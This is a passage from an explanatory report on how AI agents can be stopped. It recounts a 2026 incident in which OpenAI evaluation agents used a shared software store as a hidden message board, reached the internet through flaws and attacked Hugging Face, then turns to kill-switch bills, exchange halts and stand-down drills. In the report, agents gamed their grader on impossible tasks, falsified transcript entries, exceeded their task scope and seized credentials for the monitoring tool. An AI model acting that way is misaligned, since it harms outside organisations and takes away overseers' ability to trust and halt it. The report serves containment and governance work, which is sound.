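| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no stop | Agents gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the run could continue | Heavy agent activity made the store unavailable on 4 July |
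| 5–6 July | Signs that somebody had taken over the store | They took the store offline, rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known routes | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access and a new message board on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face saw an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July | OpenAI's evaluations continued |
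| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI ended the running evaluations and blocked new ones | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more version of the research model, after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down | OpenAI shut that version down too | The model's weights stayed locked away |

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. In that week, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

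Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Most were looking for information about the program that would score their work, so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve honestly.

METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading, and warn that these agents made mistakes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports no unexplained redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

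### Channels nobody had mapped

OpenAI's engineers had set up the software store to supply packages, not to link agents. But agents could leave entries there that other agents could read, and many of them used the same credentials. The store therefore combined two familiar kinds of integration point, shared storage and shared credentials. A search for anything that two agents can write to would have identified it as a channel.

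A better map would not have been enough, though. In the clean-up of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew about. Two days later the agents were communicating through another feature of the same store and reaching the internet through a previously unknown flaw. A map cannot include flaws that nobody has found, so an operator can only plan for such flaws, by making sure that the services agents can reach have no onward connections worth exploiting.

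The new board also didn't depend on a ringleader. METR found that agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and that the agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier one. Some agents exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face itself.

### Switches that came within reach

Agents obtained administrator rights over the store in June and again on 13 July. On 19 July they took control of a machine underneath it and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised that day's alert. This brought them dangerously close to some of the controls for stopping them, because an agent with such access might be able to interfere with the monitor or the halt. OpenAI reports no such interference, and the halt its responders began that afternoon worked.

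Many agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts of their work, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and it found no agent that had succeeded in changing an earlier entry. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may mean different records, though METR's transcripts came from OpenAI. The disagreement matters for containment because a provenance graph built on falsified entries could clear an agent that should be in quarantine.

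### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

The detector worked on 27 June, and responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and identified the message board. On-call staff then advised against stopping the run, exactly two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face. When other signs appeared on 5 July, responders dealt with a compromised server. What some staff knew had not reached the leaders in charge of incident response, who did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant.

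Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The warnings were harder to recognize at the time than they look now, because a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that resembles hacking.

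The response on 19 July was much better but still took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so a halt within two hours of the alert would have prevented that.

Operators couldn't rely on the agents to report one another either. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the others' conduct. It found between three and six, none of which told a human.

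### Work that came back

METR reports that rebuilding the store on 6 July erased every message on the old board. Even if the clean-up had achieved complete quiescence, meaning that nothing left of the stopped work could still act, the board could have returned, because OpenAI restarted the evaluation with the causes of the behaviour still in place.

One cause was in the model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. A later review of one of its training runs found that agents increasingly shared data they weren't supposed to. OpenAI thinks training reinforced the habit, and wiping a server doesn't remove what a model has learned.

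The other was in ExploitGym's tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget has plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

Leftover files caused further trouble on 19 July, when agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. They needed no contact with the earlier agents.

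An unplanned event also gives some idea of what happens when only the leading agents stop. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents ended at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. By early that day, the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone. Activity fell sharply, but almost a day later other agents were still copying Hugging Face's private source code, presumably because they already had the credentials and instructions they needed.

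### What had already left

Before Hugging Face cut them off, the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and some private data, parts of which they placed in public locations. They also posted working credentials on the message board. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials, but that wouldn't retrieve the copied code. OpenAI had to remove files its agents had stored in a stranger's account at a third company.

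The agents had also started programs on Hugging Face's own servers. If OpenAI had ended its evaluation on 12 July, those programs might have kept running until Hugging Face removed them. When Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July, the evaluation carried on at OpenAI. In the legal study *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

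Hugging Face protected itself without knowing who was behind the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source that it had contained the attack. OpenAI stopped its agents, but not until six days after the attack had ended. Operators could therefore stop the agents they ran, but not in time to protect Hugging Face.

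### Open doors and forced doors

One way to tell a configuration failure from an agent acting against its limits is to ask whether a perfectly obedient agent would have done the same damage. In Anthropic's case it might have. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, summarises Anthropic's disclosure, which was made in July 2026 and expanded in September. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, and the models' instructions described everything as a simulation. A model could therefore hit a real company by attacking its assigned target as instructed. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

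An agent that followed its instructions would not have attacked Hugging Face. The instructions in ExploitGym allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw in one target, and METR found that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope. One decided to continue after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

OpenAI's pause in September also followed agents exceeding their limits, although press accounts differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead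 linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI stopped far more than that one run, which makes sense if nobody knows which other runs have the same weakness.

The two kinds of failure need different precautions. Anthropic could have caught its open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside each test environment before starting. The same check would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed and the agents found an indirect one. Configuration still played a part there, since OpenAI chose to use a shared store and shared credentials. The distinction becomes less useful as agents improve, because a capable agent searches for mistakes that a weaker one would never find.

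### Would ordinary safeguards have been enough?

OpenAI's August summary stresses that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The test was meant to measure what the models could do, so OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the harness and standing instructions of its coding product Codex. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level. OpenAI also had a second model review records of the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

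These results make a repeat in an ordinary product less likely, but they come from the company whose safeguards are in question. The reviewer also read finished records, and such tests can't always predict what agents do after being blocked. Even a hundredfold reduction, from 700 participants to seven, would leave some risk, because a single agent's discovery was enough to draw hundreds of others into the attack. Seven agents would probably recruit far fewer, though.

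The defenders also argue that ordinary security work would have helped. TechRadar recommends knowing which credentials and network paths an agent can reach, and being able to revoke access to one system without shutting down the rest. Revoking access had mixed results in July. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by withdrawing access, but OpenAI's withdrawal on 5 July held for less than three days. Separate credentials for every agent, a store that was read-only for agents, and a halt on 27 June would each have made the attack harder, and none requires new research.

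One weakness of the reply about research settings is that companies run their most capable models there first. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the lesson also applies elsewhere, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish together.

### What greater capability changes

Critics of containment expect the assumption that agents cannot reach the switches to suffer most as agents become more capable. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable system can act strategically to resist or get around an interruption. The other assumptions depend largely on how well people do their work, but this one also depends on the agent, so a barrier that holds this year may fail against next year's model even if nobody changes it. An agent could have reason to disable a halt even without any wish to survive, if the halt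 would prevent it from finishing its task.

The July record supports only part of this. The agents gained access that could have helped them resist, and some reasoned about evading automated security checks. But METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to hide from people, and several agents risked ending their own runs to gather information for the group, which one would not expect of an agent protecting itself. Operators still have a problem, because the work can continue after the agent that began it has stopped. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then assigned work to many others.

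The assumption that every channel is known may be just as weak. In July the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and better agents will find more. Defenders can use the same skills, and OpenAI plans to have its own models search its systems for weaknesses. But defenders have to find and fix every serious flaw, because an agent needs only one to get out.

### What the companies changed, and who has checked

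OpenAI's August report lists changes that bear on all five assumptions, some complete and others still in development:

| Assumption | Change | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Every channel is known | OpenAI removed the software store from the research environment and is limiting outside connections to approved destinations | Store removed, wider limits under way |
| The switches are out of reach | High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network control | Required |
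| Somebody acts in time | Monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | Partly in use, with coverage of all work that involves tools as the goal |
| Stopped work stays stopped | OpenAI locked away the research model and reviews each workload before restarting it, with new rules on who approves a restart | Model locked away, rules in preparation |
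| Nothing has left | New controls look for data leaving through approved connections | Part of the wider network limits |

The rule for severe alerts reverses the decision of 27 June. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, so a pause could take an hour. An agent that commits one effect every two seconds would commit 1,800 in that hour. On 11 July, the agents had working Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. The rule therefore depends on catching earlier signs. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it chose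 and adjusted that monitor when it already knew what had happened.

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause like this gives a company time to find other open connections but doesn't by itself close them.

There is no independent evidence on whether the changes work. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the incident, but validating those findings does not test the new controls. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned remedies, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the causes of an incident, which could take weeks or months. The nearest thing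 to a test so far came on 20 September, less than four weeks after the report, when an agent again got past a network restriction. It is unclear from press accounts whether the new protections covered that run.

Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop and then checks that they have no access left and are doing nothing. For OpenAI, the drill would also need outside observers to restart the same evaluation with the same model after the halt and clean-up, then watch for two days to see whether the agents find one another again.

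## Who may order a stop across organisations, and what stopping costs

In July 2026, OpenAI could end its own evaluation and Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers, but neither company could do both. The invoice example has the same problem once the manufacturer buys its technology from others, as most companies do. Suppose it rents the model from an AI company, runs its three agents on a cloud host's machines and pays through a tool that a software firm owns. At 10:07, with the £18,000 still in the queue, five parties can each stop something:

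| Party | What it can stop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Every further reply to the manufacturer's agents | The queued transfer |
| The manufacturer | Its agents and their messages, and the transfer if the payment tool accepts a request to delete it | The supplier's agent |
| The cloud host | The machines that the agents run on | The queued transfer, which is on another company's machines |
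| The payment tool's owner | This transfer, or all transfers | The agents, which may still tell the supplier that the money is coming |
| The supplier | The release of the goods | The transfer |

The party best able to stop an action often lacks the information to know that it should. The payment tool's owner could delete the transfer in a second, but it sees an authorised customer paying a plausible amount. The supplier would immediately recognise that the account number is wrong, but nobody shows it the transfer. A party may also be able to stop something without being allowed to. The cloud host can switch off the machines, but its contract probably lets it do so only for reasons such as abuse or unpaid bills. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same question about AI built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim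 the right to order a stop.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can reach them all. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. *Open environments* have no central authority.

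The manufacturer's own agents fall under singular governance. The supplier's agent could fall under federated governance if the two companies agreed, for instance, that either may freeze a delivery by sending a signed notice to the other's warehouse system. Without such an agreement, the manufacturer can only send an ordinary message.

### The argument of "The Law of Stop"

Perez argues that stopping is an institution, and that lawmakers mistake it for a device, a red button. Someone has to decide what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts.

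Even a simple stop button can fail for reasons unrelated to engineering. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although the law let anyone press it, and he died ten days later. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which somebody presses the button without cause and the sudden stop injures people.

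The escalator is the first of four patterns of interruption that Perez distinguishes:

- *Simple*: anyone can see the danger and press the button, as on an escalator.
- *Sequenced*: operators must shut the parts down in a safe order, as in a chemical plant.
- *Networked*: stopping one part affects others, as on a railway.
- *Distributed*: many parties share control, the activity may continue elsewhere after a stop at one point, and the system may get around the attempt. Perez puts AI agents here.

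Real cases can combine several patterns. For example, the manufacturer's shutdown is partly sequenced because it has to fence the payment tool and disable the watchdog before it stops the agents.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents, under rules fixed in advance, to find out how often anyone stops harmful AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.

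The 80 per cent figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because an agent stopped before it does any damage is unlikely to appear in a collection of incidents. The difference between kinds of harm is more useful, and suggests that giving an official the power to halt agents would achieve little unless companies first built working switches.

Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when work may resume. Perez proposes three remedies:

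1. A duty to maintain the ability to stop at every site where an agentic system can be halted.
2. Emergency authority to order a stop at the level of infrastructure.
3. Enforceable access for authorities and independent evaluators to the evidence that a stop must rest on.

A second set of safeguards would apply when the stop itself fails. Perez describes an agentic system as including models, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, which different parties often control. In the invoice example, the first duty would therefore fall on several of the five parties in the table. This fits better than a duty on the model's provider alone, because the provider can't reach the transfer.

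### What laws, bills and guidance cover

Most of the existing and proposed rules concern a single system or a single company:

| Instrument | Status | Who could order or carry out the stop | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In force, but its high-risk duties don't apply yet | The people who oversee the system | One high-risk system |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | In committee in late November 2026 | The company, or the government in an emergency | One company's technology per order |
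| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | A senator blocked fast-tracking on 16 September | The company | Each advanced model sold in the US |
| Frontier Act, US House | Introduced in July | The commerce secretary | One company's AI development |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, US House | Announced on 9 September | Organisations, under federal guidelines | Agents in general |
| Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Interim advice since 20 August | The organisation that runs the agents | That organisation's agents |

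Article 14, as Perez quotes it, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

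Paying invoices isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the manufacturer. If it did, the manufacturer would still have to work out what a safe state is. If all three agents were idle but a wrong transfer was still in the queue, anyone who checked only the agents would think the system was safe. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including continuous risk assessment, cyber security and incident reports, but TechRadar points out that Article 55 doesn't mention a stop button.

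The United States has no federal law on stopping AI. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of agents but, according to Perez, doesn't establish who may order a halt. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed of the American proposals is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced on 23 July. It would require companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

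1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the homeland security secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of responses, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing the model gives people time to investigate without breaking off work halfway. If the provider cuts the model's speed to a tenth, an agent that would have committed 150 effects in five minutes commits only 15. But slowing the model does not affect the payment tool's queue, and an earlier version would read the same wrong number in the notes file.

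The requirements would apply to a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to a company that offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In the invoice example, they would cover the model's provider and possibly a cloud host that resells the model. The manufacturer, the supplier and probably the payment tool's owner would have no duties.

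The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a loss of control. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which wouldn't suspend the order, and could go to court within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

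The bill is more complete than one that only requires a stop button, especially because it requires somebody to check that the stop worked. But each order goes to one company. If agents from three providers were passing a fault to one another, the secretary would need three orders, and the bill has no procedure for coordinating them. It also doesn't set conditions for restarting. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days, so the government would need a faster way to learn of an emergency.

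The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they were on the open internet. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one kind of test, requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Since companies run their most capable models in tests first, removing the exclusion for anything that reaches an outside system would be safer.

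In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. His colleagues had just elected him to their party's fourth-highest post in the House.

### Other proposals, and advice that applies now

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to press the button. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His concern about scope is reasonable, and a threshold like the House bill's would largely address it.

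WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other House bills. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work out methods for finding agents and keeping them under control, such as tracking them and checking who built them. This bill is the most relevant to interacting agents, because a company can't ask another to stop its agent without knowing whose agent it is. But WLRN's account mentions no power to order a stop across companies.

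The UK government rejected a "kill switch" amendment that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking access at home wouldn't prevent people elsewhere from building or misusing models. This is a good objection to a national switch intended to end AI risk altogether, but a weaker one to a power to stop particular agents that are causing harm in Britain.

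The UK's National Cyber Security Centre instead advises organisations on their own agents. It says they should be able to shut agents down, name the people responsible for each operation, and give each agent a distinct identity with short-lived credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice isn't binding, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. Australia's equivalent body, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), warns of cascading failures and of interactions between agents that make oversight harder.

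### What stock exchanges can teach

Exchanges have long dealt with automated systems owned by different companies that react to one another within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010), a large fund's program was selling futures on the S&P 500 share index, and high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

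At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. Nobody had to identify the program that had started the trouble or decide who was at fault before the pause could begin. The pause gave buyers time to return, which suggests that a very short stop can interrupt a harmful loop between automated systems, although one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

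The pause also applied only to the futures. Many individual shares, which trade elsewhere, kept selling at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. They could do this because all the traders had agreed in advance to rules on clearly erroneous trades. The manufacturer and the holder of the wrong account have no such agreement.

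After 2010, regulators introduced separate halts for individual shares and funds. If a price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that share or fund usually stops for five minutes. On the morning of 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply again. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 such halts that day in 471 shares and funds, an average of 2.7 each.

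The halts followed separate rules but affected one another. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds. They struggle to do this when some of those shares aren't trading, and they can't do it when the fund itself is halted. Companies that stop their agents separately could have a similar problem. If the supplier's agent halts because it has received no payment confirmation, the manufacturer's agent may treat the missing reply as a fault and halt too, leaving each waiting for the other to respond.

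Agents lack several features that make exchange halts possible:

- Every order for a security on an exchange passes through that exchange, so it has complete mediation over its own trading. Agents also interact through e-mails, files and web pages.
- A price is a single number that a rule can monitor. No comparable number shows that a group of agents is spreading a wrong account number.
- An order that hasn't found a buyer or seller has no effect yet. An agent may be halfway through a job with several lasting effects when the halt arrives.

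The comparison works best for parts of the system that resemble an exchange. A bank, for instance, handles every transfer from its customers' accounts. If agents at ten companies suddenly start paying an account that none of them has used before, the bank could hold those transfers for an hour without knowing anything about the agents.

### What a stop costs

The most obvious harm from a stop is interrupted service. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A company can't improvise a way to block only some users during an emergency, because doing so depends on identities and records that must already exist.

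A stop can also disable the defences. If the manufacturer's fraud detector runs on the same provider's model as its payment agent, cutting off the model stops both, but queued transfers still go through without fraud checks. The detector should run on a different provider's model or have a simpler fallback, such as a fixed rule that holds payments to new accounts.

A halt can also leave work, such as a database move, half finished. At 10:13, when the money and the goods have both gone, a halt may block a correction that the payment agent is about to send the supplier. A good stop procedure therefore lists a few actions that may continue, such as warnings to other companies, and carries them out by a route that doesn't depend on the stopped agents.

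False alarms increase all these costs, and the company that orders a stop may not be the one that bears the loss. A provider that suspends the manufacturer's account on a mistaken alert loses a few pounds in fees, while the manufacturer may miss a day's payments. If the provider is liable for mistaken stops, it may wait too long to act on a correct alert. One compromise would be to limit its liability for short stops and require it to justify longer ones.

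Attackers can exploit a halt that triggers easily. Suppose a competitor learns that the manufacturer stops every agent for 15 minutes whenever one of them reads text that looks like an attack. Planting 32 such texts at the right intervals would keep the agents stopped for an eight-hour working day, and the competitor wouldn't need to steal a password. The manufacturer could ignore alerts after the tenth, but then the competitor could trigger ten false alarms before the real attack.

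A better defence is to require more authority for stops that can do more damage. An automatic detector could hold one payment for ten minutes. Stopping a single agent could require an authenticated command from an employee, and stopping all agents for more than an hour could require commands from two employees. Short local holds would then be of little use to an attacker, and a single stolen login couldn't shut down the company for a day. But a hold must not expire unnoticed, because the payment it releases may be one that should have been stopped.

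### A broad switch or many narrow ones

The case for a broad switch is strongest when nobody knows where a fault comes from or which agents have it, because a local stop misses unrecorded copies. A model's provider can reach all its customers at once, including those with no security staff.

Lieu argues that governments will intervene in an emergency anyway, so they should have suitable powers ready. He cites the June order against Anthropic, which relied on export controls because the government had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His argument for setting thresholds and gentler options in advance is persuasive, but it supports a planned power to intervene more than a single off switch.

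Supporters of narrow stops worry about the disruption a total shutdown could cause. A TechRadar article argues for revoking access narrowly because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and shutting them all down could do more damage than the fault. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Rebholz and the TechRadar author both work for companies that sell to such organisations, but their point about disruption doesn't depend on that.

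A rough calculation shows when a broad stop is worthwhile. Suppose a provider has 50,000 business customers and each loses £200 if the model is unavailable for an hour. A one-hour stop then costs £10 million. If the stop saves each customer at risk from an £18,000 error, it pays for itself once about 556 customers, or 1.1 per cent, are at risk. A broad stop would be far out of proportion to one wrong number in one company's notes file. But if an update has made the model misread the decimal separator on invoices, far more than 1.1 per cent of customers may be about to overpay, and stopping the model is probably cheaper than waiting for each of them to notice.

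A broad stop therefore makes most sense for failures with a shared cause, such as a faulty or dangerous model, and for faults that nobody can trace. Narrow stops are better for cascades with a known path. Companies should also build narrow stops first, because a provider's off switch doesn't affect queued transfers, running programs, stolen credentials, or models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

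### Testing a whole team with a stand-down drill

The manufacturer can't learn from a contract or a product description whether its own stop works. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, give agents no access to their systems until they pass a stand-down drill. The drill has to involve the whole team. In the invoice example, the payment agent might pass when tested alone because it has no queued transfers, but with the planner present it also has assignments, a timer and a watchdog that replaces it.

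The manufacturer could run the drill on a copy of its system connected to a test bank:

1. Start a realistic job, and make sure that it includes a queued transfer, an unread message, a running helper and a timer.
2. Order the stop at a random moment without telling the operators in advance. The person who would give the order in a real emergency should give it.
3. Try every credential and route that the agents had, using a separate program.
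4. Watch the test bank, the outgoing mail and the shared files for longer than the longest delay in the system.
5. Restart the team and check whether any of the old work comes back.

Observers can easily end the fourth step too early. If the stop comes at 10:07 and they leave at 10:30, they will miss the timer that resubmits failed transfers at 11:00. They should also record how long the last effect took to stop, how much healthy work the stop interrupted and whether anyone had to be woken to approve it, since a team that can stop in five seconds will keep running while the only person who may order the stop is asleep.

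A failed drill reveals a real weakness that the manufacturer can fix. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only one version of the system at the moments tested. If the team passes 30 randomly timed drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive passes, which is practical only if software runs most of the drills. Even then, the drills would not reveal a route that neither the agents nor the testers tried, and a new model, tool or shared folder can make the old results obsolete.

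The drill also covers only the manufacturer unless the other companies take part. The supplier and the payment tool's owner could join once a year, with a test order and a test payment. The manufacturer would send its signed notice to freeze the delivery, and the supplier would check that the goods stayed in the warehouse. This would test people as well as software, including whether anyone at the supplier understands the notice and has the authority to act on it at 10:11.
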